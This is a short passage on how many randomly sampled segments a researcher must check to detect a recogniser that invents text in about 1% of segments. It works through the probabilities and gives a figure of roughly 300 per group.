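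The sample also has to be large enough to catch rare errors. If a recogniser invents text in 1% of segments, a check of 100 random segments has a 37% chance of finding none. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, a researcher has to check about 300 random segments and find no invented text. A study that compares groups needs that many from each group.
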